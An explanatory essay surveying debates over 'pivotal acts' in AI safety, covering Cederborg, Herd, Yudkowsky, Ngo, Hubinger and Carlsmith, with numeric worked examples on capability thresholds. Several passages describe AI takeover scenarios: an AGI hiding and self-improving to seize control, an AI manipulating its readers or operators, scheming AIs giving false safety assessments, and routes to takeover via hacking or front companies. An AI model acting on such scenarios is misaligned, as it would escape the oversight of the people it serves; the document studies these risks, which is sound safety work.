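The group already has a popular design for the sovereign AI and plans to study it at length before doing anything. Then the members with the newest enhancement realise that it has changed their values. If the others find out, they may take away these members' votes. These members would then have no say in how the AI works out what people really want, how it handles people who disagree about how to settle disagreements, or who can switch it off at the last moment. They may care deeply about something that nobody else cares about, so they have a strong reason to launch the AI while they can still influence it.

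They might well persuade the others. Their enhancement was chosen because it makes people good at getting things done, and being able to explain an important new idea is hard to separate from being able to persuade people in general. They could even use true arguments for haste, such as that the limited AI might be manipulating the group, or that the next enhancement might produce a powerful mind with alien values that hides the change, as has just happened.

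The danger is an unnoticed flaw in the popular design. The group is very good at making an AI pursue a chosen goal, but Cederborg thinks judging whether the goal is good is a different skill, just as knowing how to land a person on the Moon is different from predicting how the landing will affect society. Choosing people for the first skill might even select against the second. A few enhanced people might also be worse at judging goals than the best of several billion ordinary people, especially in a hurry.

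Cederborg supports this with a real proposal, a version of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). CEV is Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought more clearly. According to Cederborg, the version called Parliamentarian CEV gives extra influence to people who value hurting others for its own sake, and the most to those who want to hurt everyone as much as possible. An AI that carried out this design perfectly could produce a future far worse than extinction. The flaw went unnoticed for years, even though the design was well known.

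The argument also works without the enhanced humans. In another of Cederborg's examples, ordinary voters control the limited AI, and launching a sovereign one takes a two-thirds majority. A party that has enough votes now but is slowly losing them has a reason to launch before its support falls below two-thirds. If its support is 70% and drops by one point a year, it has a little over three years, even if no rival AI project exists.

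Readers disagreed about whether an AI that might gain so little time can count as performing a pivotal act. Cederborg's original title called it a pivotal act AI, but he changed the title because he hadn't meant to imply that launching it was good. He then described a clearer case, in which an AI authorised by the UN Security Council saves humanity from near-certain extinction. Voters must then quickly choose a goal for its successor, and one option has a hidden flaw that would lead humanity to die out gently over a few dozen generations.

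Cederborg accepts that each detail of his story makes it less likely, but he offers it as a counterexample to the belief that people can safely put off studying goals until after a pivotal act. A counterexample only has to be possible, so the story doesn't show that internal deadlines are likely. His deadlines also depend on the voting rules. If the limited AI refused to launch anything for two hundred years, no faction could gain by rushing a launch. But someone would have to choose that rule beforehand, and factions that expected to be weaker in two hundred years would have good reason to oppose it. The act would then require a lasting settlement among the factions in control, as well as a victory over their rivals.

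### Solved alignment without a pivotal act

Attempting a pivotal act is risky, but Seth Herd, who writes about alignment on LessWrong, argues that forgoing one could also end in disaster, even with good alignment methods. He expects the first AGIs to follow their operators' instructions, partly because this is probably easier than aligning them with the values of humanity as a whole, and partly because people who run AGI projects like power.

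He doubts that those people will use their AGI for a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI will have no miraculous technology for destroying GPUs. It would have to sabotage other projects through their software and then watch the world for new ones. This might fail or start a nuclear war. Company leaders may not have the nerve to try it. Governments are more likely to try, but their attempts would carry a greater risk of escalation.

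In Herd's scenario, AGIs that can improve themselves spread, each obeying a different owner, until one owner tells an AGI to hide, make itself more capable and take over. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, played only once, in which whoever moves first probably wins. The owners would still be a danger even if alignment had removed the risk of accidents.

The risk of a ruinous attack rises with the number of owners. Suppose each owner has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering one. Nine owners, as many as there are nuclear-armed states, would have about a 64% chance of getting through fifty years without an attack, while a hundred owners would have less than a 1% chance. Herd similarly thought that humanity might survive for some time, though not indefinitely, with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments.

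Some of his readers doubted that attackers would have such an advantage outside a few fields such as biotechnology. One suggested that more participants would make deterrence stronger, because everyone else could unite against an aggressor. Another pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. If treating the situation as a fight to the death would obviously lead to disaster, the AGIs should be able to tell their owners so and propose something better. Such advice would help with owners who want to avoid disaster, but much less with one who expects to win.

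A sharper objection was that Herd's premises contradict each other. If the first attacker can win and keep everyone else down, the winning attack is itself a pivotal act, so such acts can't be so hard. Herd answered that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. Careful people might put it off until it became bloodier still, and the worst actor might then go first. This answer seems right, because a conqueror has an easier task than someone trying to stabilise the world and doesn't need to spare cities, preserve anyone's freedom or hand power back afterwards.

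Herd still saw no workable solution in the replies. His remaining hope was that the first leaders to talk with a superhuman AGI would find the danger obvious. They could then declare a worldwide moratorium, share the AGI's benefits widely enough to bring other governments in, and use it to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Meanwhile, the AGI could help them work out how to align a sovereign AI with human values. One reader expected AI companies to do none of this, because blocking other people's projects would be risky, probably illegal, and, in the companies' view, none of their business.

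## The proposed acts and what each demands of an AI

A leader willing to act would still need a specific task for the AI. The proposals range from destroying the world's AI chips to making scientists smarter. Some require the AI to invent technology that no human could design, while another requires almost nothing from AI but works only if somebody has already stopped the AI race.

### Disabling AI hardware everywhere

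The best-known example is to destroy every GPU in the world. In September 2021, in the first of his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky imagined tiny self-copying machines that would spread through the open air and melt only GPUs. He said in the same message that he wouldn't choose this act and had another in mind for which an AI would be easier to align, but he didn't say what it was.

Yudkowsky uses the example of burning all GPUs to indicate roughly how powerful an AI would have to be, and how far an adequate act would lie outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as politically acceptable. His 2022 essay for MIRI calls the example "a mild overestimate" of the power required. If it weren't an overestimate, he points out, it would be the least demanding act available and he couldn't disown it. In his reply to Critch, he said he also words the example bluntly because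 acts of this kind are frightening and vague descriptions hide that.

The yardstick for a proposed alignment method is whether it would work on an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. Yudkowsky thinks many clever-sounding methods fail immediately because they suit only systems too weak to do this. However, the test is reliable only if shutting down the GPUs is just slightly harder than the easier act he has in mind, and nobody else can check this while that act stays secret. If a much easier act would be enough, the test rejects alignment methods that would have been adequate.

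To destroy the world's chips, the AI would have to invent a new technology, find chips in data centres, offices and bedrooms, tell them apart from the electronics in a hospital scanner, and stop when it had finished. This is hard to align because the developers can't list in advance everything its machines would meet in the open world. They also can't train the AI on the task itself, because modern AI systems learn from enormous numbers of attempts and, as Yudkowsky points out, people would notice the failed ones. Both the AI's skill and its good behaviour would have to carry over from safe practice to a very different task.

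Yudkowsky also doubts that people could check the plan first. He argues that if they could foresee all its effects, the AI would be much weaker than humans in that field. This seems too quick, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. But a sudoku has rules that settle whether the answer is right, whereas a new machine could have side effects that nobody thought to look for.

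In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed what a mind would have to do to invent nanotechnology. Yudkowsky's list included throwing away generalisations that had worked before, finding new ways to represent a question, and working out which questions to ask. The AI would have to do this in fields where simulating a billion practice examples would take too much computation. He asked why something that powerful wouldn't also notice that the world contains humans, or notice itself.

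Ngo suggested that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, does only a very small part of this work, because it can't generate new abstract concepts. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that it couldn't use them either. Ngo found this fairly persuasive, but he still expected people to find increasingly clever ways of using narrow systems. If there weren't enough simulations to learn from, for example, they could train another narrow system to help. Yudkowsky replied that they wouldn't have enough examples to train that system either. He couldn't absolutely rule out a machine that does science by thinking 10,000 shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour, but he thought it very unlikely. If such a machine is possible, the engineering behind this act might need a much less dangerous mind than he supposes.

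Since people could make more chips, the AI would also have to keep watch indefinitely, and it might eventually have to watch other hardware too. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be surprised if people could eventually run an AGI on a home computer from 1995, perhaps after a hundred or a thousand years of work.

### Uploading researchers

In Arbital's example of uploading, an AI builds a brain scanner and computers, and its operators use them to run copies of fifty researchers' minds at 10,000 times normal speed. The AI can design molecular machinery, but its developers have barred it from modelling human minds in great detail. It therefore has to work out how to copy brains accurately without simulating whole brains as tests.

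Barring the AI from studying minds closely should make it worse at manipulating people, and the equipment could stay in one building instead of spreading across the world. But the AI would be about as capable at engineering as one that could burn all GPUs. Somebody else would also have to judge whether an upload is still the same person, sane and unaltered, because the restricted AI couldn't.

At 10,000 times normal speed, each researcher gets 27 years of thought in a day and about 830 years in a month. Together, the fifty would do more than 41,000 years of work in that month. Three months, the low end of Yudkowsky's estimate for the first builders' window, would give each researcher 2,500 years.

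However, only their thinking speeds up. An experiment that takes an hour on an ordinary computer would feel to them like fourteen months, and a month-long training run would feel like 830 years. Suppose ordinary researchers would need a century to solve alignment, including ten years of waiting for experiments that can't be sped up. The uploads would finish the thinking in just over three days but still need the ten years for experiments. The proposal is therefore far more valuable if people can solve alignment mostly by thinking.

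The fifty researchers would also have to stay sane and keep cooperating for centuries with no new colleagues. They might share a blind spot that more time would not fix. Even if they succeeded, they would still need a way to stop others from building AI carelessly.

The scanning technology is a hazard. Arbital's list of existential catastrophes includes a detailed brain scan that reveals how the brain's algorithms work and so quickly leads to a misaligned AI built on the same principles. A project to upload researchers would therefore have to keep its scans secret from its rivals.

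One person who replied to Critch suggested using uploads to stabilise the world directly. Thousands of fast-running copies of the best thinkers could monitor AGI projects everywhere and intervene "in a more surgical way" than by destroying property. This would be less destructive than burning GPUs, but the uploads would need access to other people's computers and the power to shut projects down. They would also be hard to hold to account, because they would run fast enough to have 27 years of thinking time before a meeting the next day.

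It is unclear whether anyone would use an early superintelligence this way. In the LessWrong discussion *Then maybe we should enhance human intelligence*, one commenter said that in a well-coordinated world, they would choose to have a weak superintelligence help with brain emulation. They thought that in the actual world, this probably depends on whether the first developer can resist telling the system to improve itself and instead gives the best alignment researchers time to study it.

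### Raising human intelligence

Making living people smarter requires the least from AI. It was on Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts, and Yudkowsky has since argued for it publicly, including in The Trajectory's interview *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. A fuller case appears in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with MIRI colleague Nate Soares.

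Yudkowsky and Soares think people aren't yet clever enough to judge reliably whether they have solved alignment, though neither thinks the problem is unsolvable. Alchemists likewise couldn't tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a convincing feeling of insight. Their mistakes didn't wipe out humanity, so chemistry could progress through repeated failure. Yudkowsky and Soares expect no second chance with superintelligence.

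They hope for people one or two steps beyond Albert Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Einstein worked out general relativity largely by thinking, from little evidence. Researchers a little beyond his level might catch themselves rationalising and stop expecting clever ideas to work when they won't. This is speculative, since nobody has met such a person. Great scientists have also been stubbornly wrong, so intelligence may not bring good judgement.

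Enhanced humans have an advantage over AI because they start out with roughly human motives. A modestly enhanced researcher would have the same kind of brain and the same emotions as everyone else. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a group of such researchers might try to seize power, so they would choose visibly altruistic people, enhance them slowly, and put them in an institution with good incentives. Going slowly should help with the problem in Cederborg's story, where an enhancement changes people's values before the others notice, but the change could still go unnoticed.

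A commenter in the LessWrong discussion claimed that existing human genes contain enough variation to produce someone with a predicted IQ of around 1,700. That figure assumes that the effects of a huge number of genetic variants keep adding up far beyond any combination that has ever occurred. IQ also compares people with one another, so it isn't clear what a score of 1,700 would mean. Yudkowsky and Soares's plan needs a far smaller gain, and they still call it "very uncertain" whether the plan would work.

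AI might contribute a little through carefully targeted biotechnology research, but the larger obstacle is time. If the method worked only on embryos, somebody born in 2030 would be 25 in 2055. Yudkowsky and Soares write that enhanced researchers would need years or decades, and probably couldn't solve alignment during an arms race, so they want to shut down the AI companies first. On this view, raising human intelligence doesn't stabilise anything by itself and depends on some other act to gain the time it needs.

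### Having AI solve alignment

In the September 2021 conversation, Ngo suggested a different pivotal act, having AI "make progress on the alignment problem faster than humans can". Yudkowsky thought this was more dangerous than building nanomachines, although it looks much safer because the AI would only produce ideas for people to read. He said that if developers could do it safely, they should first use a lower level of alignment to carry out some other pivotal act.

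He considered designing nanosystems lethally dangerous, but less so than solving alignment, because alignment seemed to require an AI that could write AI code and model human psychology "in tremendous detail". An AI with the first skill could build a more powerful successor, and one with the second could manipulate the people reading its work. Ideally, an engineering AI would know very little about AI code or human psychology.

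Ngo replied that solving intellectual problems seems different from achieving outcomes in the world. Yudkowsky answered that every output of an AI has effects in the world, whatever its developers call the task. He expected that 98% of the first workable approach, if there ever is one, would be keeping the AI away from dangerous topics it doesn't need. The other 2% would be getting it to think about one dangerous topic without coming up with a plan that kills everyone.

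They agreed that an AI might become superhuman at proving theorems without becoming dangerous nearly as quickly. Science is harder because people have to understand and judge the results, whereas a program can check a proof. The AI also has to form hypotheses about the real world and may have to plan experiments, which means searching for actions that will have particular effects. Yudkowsky granted that an AI would be safer if it only analysed data that others had collected, such as particle collider results, but he knew of no pivotal act that needed only this.

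Ngo thought these abilities come in degrees. An AI trained on experiments lasting a few hours or days might understand the results very well and still lose track of what it was doing after a week. He also argued that evolution had shaped human brains for seeking power much more than for doing science, so an AI as good as Einstein at science should be easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world.

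Yudkowsky agreed that limiting how much an AI can attend to at once was an obvious precaution, but he doubted it would hold. He recalled a language model trained on passages of about 380 tokens (fragments of text) that later handled about 4,000. He also compared the problem to building a system that can drive red cars well but can't drive blue ones. Developers might get the system to refuse to drive blue cars, but they couldn't make it unable to drive them.

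The conversation didn't settle how closely these skills are linked. Yudkowsky's reply is strongest against an AI that solves the whole problem by itself, and weaker if people can divide the work so that no single system needs all the dangerous knowledge.

Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) proposes a division of this kind. Developers would first automate experimental work, then use those AI researchers to test and improve ways of evaluating the rest of alignment research. An AI that runs thousands of small experiments may not need a detailed model of human psychology. In *AI for AI safety*, Carlsmith calls automated alignment research the most important way to use AI to make AI safe.

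It could still fail through honest mistakes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that AIs doing alignment research could produce convincing but catastrophically wrong safety assessments even if they aren't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). This is because much alignment work is hard for people to supervise. Developers might then deploy a misaligned system in good faith.

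The same tools would also help people build more powerful AI. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that this work may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research, because it has objective measures of success, such as revenue, and because people can recover from failures and try again. Suppose that without AI help, alignment would take ten years and dangerous AI fifteen. If AI made alignment research five times faster and the dangerous research ten times faster, alignment would take two years and dangerous AI one and a half. Alignment would then be solved six months after dangerous AI was built, instead of five years before.

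Even a complete solution would end the acute risk period only if it were cheap enough for everyone to adopt, or if whoever had it could stop those who refused.

### Using a predictive model

These acts might be safer with an AI that only makes predictions. In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) considered how people could use a large language model that has learned to predict what they would observe in the world. Users would give it observations and ask what comes next. For example, they might describe a researcher starting a project and ask for the results a year later.

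The model wouldn't need goals of its own, but it could still be dangerous. If it predicted that a malign superintelligence had written the future research paper, it would produce what that superintelligence would write. Users would have to choose their descriptions carefully, so that the model predicted the work of humans. Even then, Hubinger and colleagues thought they knew how to keep such models aligned only up to the level people could achieve without AI.

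The list of possible pivotal acts begins with safety research. An early version might be a model that imitates one researcher who has slept well and is in a good mood. People's best and worst days differ so much that an endless run of good days could be very productive, even if the model never produced an idea the researcher couldn't have had.

The model could also give warnings. Before launching an AGI, its builders could ask the model what cameras around the world would show afterwards. If it predicted ruins, they should probably believe it. If it predicted that everything would look fine, they would learn much less, because a capable AGI might have taken over and made the world look good to the cameras. A warning also only helps if it reaches the builders and changes their minds, and there may be several groups of them.

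Persuasion would be a more active use. The model could search many possible arguments for those most likely to get other developers to slow down, work on safety, or join a single project. Hubinger and colleagues suggest keeping to predictions of a few days to a week, and consider this use quite risky even then. The most effective argument the model finds may be for something false, so they want people to make sure a claim is true before using AI to promote it. Even when the claim is true, agreement means less if the AI got it by exploiting people's weaknesses.

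In his 2022 essay, Yudkowsky dismisses a milder version, in which GPT-4 improves public debate by posting scientifically literate arguments on Twitter, because he thinks it would be "cool" but wouldn't stop the next AI project. That objection is fair for general education, but a few private conversations that convinced the heads of every leading laboratory would do much more, at least until somebody else caught up.

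Predictive models might also help to develop brain emulation or very small-scale manufacturing, though Hubinger and colleagues admit it is somewhat unclear what people would do next with either. The models' owners could also make a great deal of money by predicting new technology in other fields, then spend it on safety work or on paying researchers to stop making AI more powerful. Money alone isn't pivotal by Arbital's standard, and paying researchers to stop might attract others who hoped for the same offer.

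Every item on the list is vulnerable to careless users. Training a powerful model is expensive, but asking it a dangerous question costs almost nothing. A careful team's rivals would soon have equally good models and might accidentally ask for the work of a malign superintelligence. Even someone on the careful team might ask about their great-grandchildren, or about stock prices in the year they planned to retire, and receive a manipulative answer. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the first developers would have to take decisive action quickly, but in practice they expect gradual progress, with people using each better model for more of these purposes.

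Yudkowsky had already objected to the general approach in 2021. He said that people who want a pivotal act that consists only of predicting text are trying to get a full AGI's abilities by predicting text about deep reasoning, and that this doesn't avoid the danger. His objection is strongest for the research use, where the predictions are only as good as the thinking the model can reproduce. It is weaker for warnings, which might be useful even from a model that couldn't invent anything.

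### Monitoring, verification and negotiation

After the later conversation, Soares suggested that part of the disagreement was about how easily politics or "nonscary" AI could end the acute risk period. Such an approach would use AI to help people watch one another, without having it invent anything. AI systems could look for hidden data centres, examine records of how companies use their chips, and help governments find terms they would all accept. They would need to be reliable and work on a large scale, but might not need to be cleverer than their operators.

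Software keeps improving, which makes inspection harder. Ngo cited an OpenAI estimate of a 44-fold improvement in algorithmic efficiency over seven years. At that rate, a dangerous project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 2,300 in seven years and about 50 in fourteen. Inspectors who began by checking a few enormous buildings would eventually have to find projects small enough to fit in a basement.

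Yudkowsky accepted that if AGI were like nuclear weapons, with clearly marked danger points and no temptation to push it further, the great powers might keep it under control for seven years by holding all the chips used for training. He thought AGI would be harder to contain because it could make more money as its owners made it more powerful, until it passed an unmarked point and destroyed the world. He also worried that a new approach to AI would eventually force governments to control individual GPUs.

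A monitoring AI must also be accurate. Suppose it checks a million computing sites, ten of which hide a dangerous project. If it detects each of the ten with 99% probability, independently of the others, it has only about a 90% chance of finding them all. If it also flags one innocent site in a thousand, inspectors will have about a thousand false alarms to check, which they could manage, but only if the sites' owners let them in.

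More ambitious monitoring can again require superhuman AI. Critch imagined an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a worldwide network of devices physically shuts down equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied by asking whether this meant having AGIs with superhuman security skills rewrite the world's computer systems. He also asked who would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. These questions are worth asking of any monitoring scheme, because someone must still stop a forbidden project after it is found.

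AI might be more useful where governments already want a deal but don't trust each other. An AI inspector could examine a rival's training records and report only whether they comply with the deal, without revealing any secrets. Both sides would have to trust the inspector, which would be an attractive target for hackers. An AI negotiator could search through far more possible terms than diplomats can, but it couldn't find a deal if one government would rather race. In the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, described by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China reach a verified agreement, and people spend a decade cautiously solving alignment.

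### The acts compared

The comparison below assumes that each act works roughly as its supporters hope. "Consent" means the agreement of people outside the project, especially rival developers and governments.

| Act | Ability the AI needs | Contact with the outside world | Reversibility | Dependence on consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disabling AI hardware | Inventing new technology and finding every relevant chip | Very high, since it acts everywhere | Low for the damage, though people could build new chips if the AI stopped | None |
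| Uploading researchers | Inventing brain scanning and emulation | Low while the uploads only think, high if they police other projects | Operators can switch the computers off, but can't undo a leak of the scans | Low for the research, high if others must adopt the results |
| Raising human intelligence | Little or none | Ordinary medical research | Low for the people enhanced, high for the programme | Very high, because AI development has to stop first |
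| Having AI solve alignment | Advanced research, perhaps including AI design and human psychology | Through everyone who reads or uses its work | High until somebody deploys a system based on a flawed solution | High, unless someone can stop builders who ignore the solution |
| Predicting research or disasters | Accurate prediction of people and events | Through the people who read its answers | High until people act on a bad answer | High, because builders have to follow the advice |
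| Persuading other developers | Predicting how people respond to arguments | High, since it works by influencing people | Uncertain, because people may not recover from manipulation | High in form, though manipulation could make the consent worthless |
| Making money from predictions | Forecasting new technology | Through markets and companies | Fairly high | High, because researchers have to accept the money |
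| Monitoring and negotiation | Reliable detection and analysis, with little invention | High, since monitors need access to many computers | Fairly high, if governments can still dismantle the system | High, unless powerful states force others to comply |

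## The case that the danger comes first

Whether AI could carry out a stabilising act before it could cause an existential catastrophe depends on how three levels of ability compare. The pivotal threshold, P, is the lowest level that is enough for a stabilising act. The danger threshold, D, is the lowest level at which a misaligned system could cause an existential catastrophe. The alignment limit, A, is the highest level at which developers can still make a system reliably do what they intend.

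If P is below D, a developer can perform the act with an AI too weak to cause a catastrophe, so the act is safe even if the AI is misaligned. If P is at or below A, the act is safe because the AI reliably does what its developers want, even if it could kill everyone. If P is above A and no lower than D, anyone who attempts the act must use an AI that could kill everyone and that nobody knows how to control.

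These levels can all vary. P differs from act to act, falls if governments help, and rises as more projects need stopping. D rises if people get better at defending themselves, and A rises as researchers learn more about alignment. Placing the levels on a single scale is also a simplification.

Safety through weakness needs a comfortable gap between P and D, because developers won't know exactly where either is. If P is 58, D is 60, and tests of a system's ability can be off by five points, a developer can't be sure that the system is both useful and harmless.

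### A worked example

Suppose a leading developer's AI is at 40 on this scale and gains 5 points a month. D is 60 and P is 70. A rival trails by six months and improves at the same rate. These numbers are illustrative.

The leader passes D in month 4 and P in month 6, and the rival passes D in month 10. A stabilising act that takes three months finishes in month 9, before the rival passes D. One that takes eight months finishes in month 14, when the rival has had a dangerous system for four months. Nothing reliably prevents the rival from causing a catastrophe in that time, though it might not cause one immediately.

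The time available for the act is the leader's head start plus (D − P) divided by the monthly rate of progress. Here that is 6 + (60 − 70)/5, or four months. The leader can therefore still succeed even when the danger comes first, provided its head start is long enough and it can align a system at level 70. The table shows the effect of changing some of the assumptions.

| Situation | Act can start | Rival reaches D | Time for the act |
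|---|---|---|---|
| Danger first (D = 60, P = 70) | Month 6 | Month 10 | 4 months |
| Usefulness first (P = 60, D = 70) | Month 4 | Month 12 | 8 months |
| Danger first, everyone progresses twice as fast, and the rival starts just as many points behind | Month 3 | Month 5 | 2 months |
| Danger first, and A starts at 50 and rises by 2.5 points a month | Month 8 | Month 10 | 2 months |

If usefulness comes first, the leader gets twice as long and doesn't need to have solved alignment, because it can hold its system between 60 and 70. In the last row, the leader's system reaches the alignment limit in month 4. The leader then has to slow its system to the pace of alignment research while the rival keeps gaining, so the three-month act finishes a month late.

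### The argument against weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky argues that P is not below D for any act. He makes the case in his 2022 essay for MIRI, which he also posted on LessWrong as *AGI Ruin*, where it drew more than 700 comments. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. If weak means were enough to stop every other builder, people could do it now, and they can't.
2. Stopping every other builder takes a great deal of power, because the other builders don't want to stop and are about as capable as whoever is trying to stop them.
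3. An AI with that much power is not passively safe.
4. So there is no weak pivotal act.

Yudkowsky adds that people have looked for a weak pivotal act and that nobody has successfully named one. This is some evidence that none exists, but how much depends on how hard they looked and where.

"Weak" describes the AI that performs a pivotal act, though readers often take it to describe the act. *Is this a weak pivotal act*, a question from a reader, proposes nanobots that eat only evil AGIs, and asks whether this might fail to be weak because it is too active or illegal. Neither matters, but the act still isn't weak, because an AI would have to invent the nanobots and teach them to recognise an evil AGI. That is probably harder than recognising a GPU, so an act that does less damage can require a more capable AI.

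### Whether people could already act

In a 2021 conversation with Ngo about what the first builders of AGI would have to do, Yudkowsky said that if the pivotal act didn't require superintelligence, "we could go do that thing right now". He knew of no such act that humans could manage by themselves.

Even if he is right, this shows only that P is above what people can do with the AI they have, not that P is as high as D. AlphaFold, for example, predicts protein shapes that people couldn't work out without it, and it is no threat to anyone. The claim also needs checking again whenever AI improves, because people might be able to do things with later systems that they couldn't do with those of 2022.

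The premise also seems to mistake people's unwillingness to act for inability. One commenter on *AGI Ruin* asked why nobody should attempt a pivotal act without an AGI, perhaps by influencing governments and armies. The commenter pointed out that China had locked down enormous cities and could probably halt AI research within its borders, and that Western governments had tightly managed their economies during the Second World War. Yudkowsky and Soares's own plan for enhancing human intelligence begins with shutting down the AI companies. That doesn't require AI, and the main obstacle is that governments don't want to do it.

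Ivan Vendrov, another commenter, thought there were "tons of weak pivotal acts", such as using narrow AI, or AI slightly above human level, to help the leading powers coordinate an emergency response. Yudkowsky replied that if the superpowers wanted to coordinate, he could coordinate them himself, so a lack of intelligence isn't the obstacle. If they didn't want to, the AI would have to control their minds, and an AI that could do that would be strong enough to kill people if it were misaligned.

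Vendrov thought this left out everything in between, since an AI could be more persuasive than Yudkowsky without being able to control anyone's mind. He expected someone to build a narrow AI with substantially superhuman persuasive ability within five years, and suggested that merely demonstrating it in public would be a strong argument for coordination.

Vendrov seems right that there are options between useless advice and mind control. Governments sometimes change their minds because of an accident or new evidence, without anybody becoming cleverer. But Yudkowsky's reply shows that a weak AI is not much help while governments still refuse, and they might refuse until it is too late. His premise is therefore plausible as a forecast of what people will do, but much less so as a claim about what they could do. He needs that second, stronger claim to conclude that only a powerful AI would be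 enough.

### Whether stopping everyone takes great power

The premise about power is most convincing for a private laboratory acting alone. Its rivals have similar chips, staff and AI systems, and they would resist. To stop all of them within a few months, the laboratory would need something they couldn't match, such as a technology nobody else had thought of.

Much of a government's power, by contrast, does not depend on intelligence. It can close a data centre with a court order and a few police officers, or by cutting off the electricity. P measures only the power that the AI must supply, not all the power that the act takes, so the same act could have a high P for a company and a low P for an alliance of states.

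This works less well across borders, against secret projects, and as better software reduces the number of chips a dangerous project needs. One commenter thought nobody could justify giving regulation a zero chance of success, and expected rules on hardware to be more robust than rules on research. As an extreme case, the commenter suggested a worldwide ban on developing hardware beyond its 1990 level. Yudkowsky has guessed that people might eventually run an AGI on a home computer from 1995. If he is right, a permanent ban might have to be about that severe. A milder ban might still last long enough for researchers to solve alignment.

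### Whether an AI that strong must be dangerous

The argument depends mainly on the premise that such an AI isn't passively safe. Yudkowsky supports this premise with an analogy to driving, where skill with red cars carries over to blue ones. He likewise expects an AI that is good enough at a world-saving task to be good at dangerous tasks that nobody trained it for.

Yudkowsky has some evidence for this. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson expected AI systems to need separate training in many fields, with little carrying over from one to the next. Yudkowsky replied that humans design cars without a part of the brain for car design. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, later had a simpler design than even Yudkowsky had expected, and its abilities carried over more widely than he had expected.

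He also argued that people who don't know what two skills have in common will overestimate how easily they can have one without the other. Humans prove theorems and manipulate people with the same brains, which evolved for making handaxes and dealing with other humans, even though the two skills look unrelated. Ngo replied that people who don't know how various skills work also tend toward the opposite bias of lumping them together. Yudkowsky agreed that someone who had never heard of eyes and ears would be too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear. Either bias could be the larger one, so this part of the argument is largely inconclusive.

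The comparison fits some acts much better than others. An AI that can design airborne machines that destroy GPUs can probably design ones that kill people. Checking a company's chip records for consistency has much less in common with overthrowing a government. Acts such as designing a brain scanner fall in between, and nobody knows how much of the skill would carry over to destructive acts.

Yudkowsky accepts that the link varies. He imagined aliens who would hand over an aligned superintelligence in exchange for a computer-checkable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He thought people might then save the world with a shallow system that had memorised a huge number of patterns from mathematical proofs, though he wasn't sure it would work. If it did, P would be below D. But he claims that in the real world every sufficient act requires skills much closer to the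 dangerous ones. People have to check that claim act by act.

#### A candidate that people could check

One commenter suggested that people could safely use an AI's plan if they could check it, since checking a plan is often easier than inventing one. Yudkowsky replied that nobody could ever produce an example of a pivotal act that people could check this way, and demanded that somebody name one.

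Another commenter then proposed that the AI build software for designing molecules, and that people test the software's predictions piece by piece. People would then use it to design nanotechnology and a machine for uploading minds, so the AI would never see or touch the final designs. Yudkowsky said he had to think about this for more than five seconds, which he called "a huge victory". He said the AI would find it harder to sneak in something harmful through the tool's code alone.

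The commenter called this a strong act that people could check. The act depends on an AI that is good enough at engineering to build the tool but not good enough at strategy to manipulate its users through it. The commenter found such an AI plausible but admitted there was no easy argument for it.

#### How low the danger threshold is

People also disagree about how capable an AI has to be before it is dangerous. In the essay for MIRI, Yudkowsky gives several examples of a dangerous level:

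- An AI that can build nanomachines and has permission to do so.
- An AI that can design them, get onto the internet without permission, and pay someone to put the ingredients together.
- An AI that can hack enough computers to build something smarter than itself.
- An AI that can treat people as machinery to manipulate, and has any way of exchanging messages with them.
- An AI that can improve itself until it can do one of these things.

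The first example describes any AI that could destroy the world's GPUs with nanomachines. For that act, P is at least as high as D because of what the act involves. This doesn't establish how P compares with D for acts that don't need nanotechnology.

A sceptical commenter on *AGI Ruin* thought D was a good deal higher than Yudkowsky supposed, at least if nanomachines are impossible. An AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, with nobody left to run the power stations, so it would first need robots that could mine, smelt, drive trucks, repair pipes and build more robots. Someone replied that an AI could hide for a year or two, set up companies with human employees, and have them develop those robots as ordinary products. The sceptic doubted that people would fail to notice for that long. This disagreement is mainly about extinction, but an AI that permanently took control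 and kept people alive to run the power stations would also cause an existential catastrophe.

The sceptic had asked for any route to takeover that didn't use nanomachines. One person answered that this was like asking which moves a chess program will use to beat a human, when people can predict only that it will win. The reply is reasonable, but it weakens Yudkowsky's demand for a named pivotal act. If people can't foresee how an AI would take over, they may also fail to foresee how it would help stabilise the world. The two cases aren't quite equal, because an AI too weak to be dangerous is also less likely to come up with something nobody has thought of.

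### The first critical try

If P is at least as high as D, the outcome depends entirely on alignment, and Yudkowsky thinks developers will have only one chance to get it right. In his view, they can learn from their mistakes with weak systems, but the first misaligned system they run at a dangerous level will kill everyone.

Suppose a team has a 30% chance of aligning a dangerous system on any given attempt. If it could survive its failures, ten independent attempts would give it a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure is fatal, its chance is only 30%. Repeated attempts would help even more than this calculation suggests, since the team would learn something from each failure.

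Yudkowsky sets a fairly low standard for success. He would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thinks the problem can be solved, and writes that people with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. But simple methods that work can take a long time to find. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated and fragile function to determine how strongly each artificial neuron responds, before researchers discovered that they could do much better by replacing negative numbers with zero. Yudkowsky thinks developers will still be relying on similarly fragile methods when they face their first dangerous system.

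He thinks practice on weak systems won't be enough, mainly because developers can't train a system by letting it do lethal things and correcting it afterwards. As in the GPU example, good behaviour learned in safe practice has to carry over to a setting where the AI has new options, and developers can't observe whether a system would overpower them while it has no way to do so.

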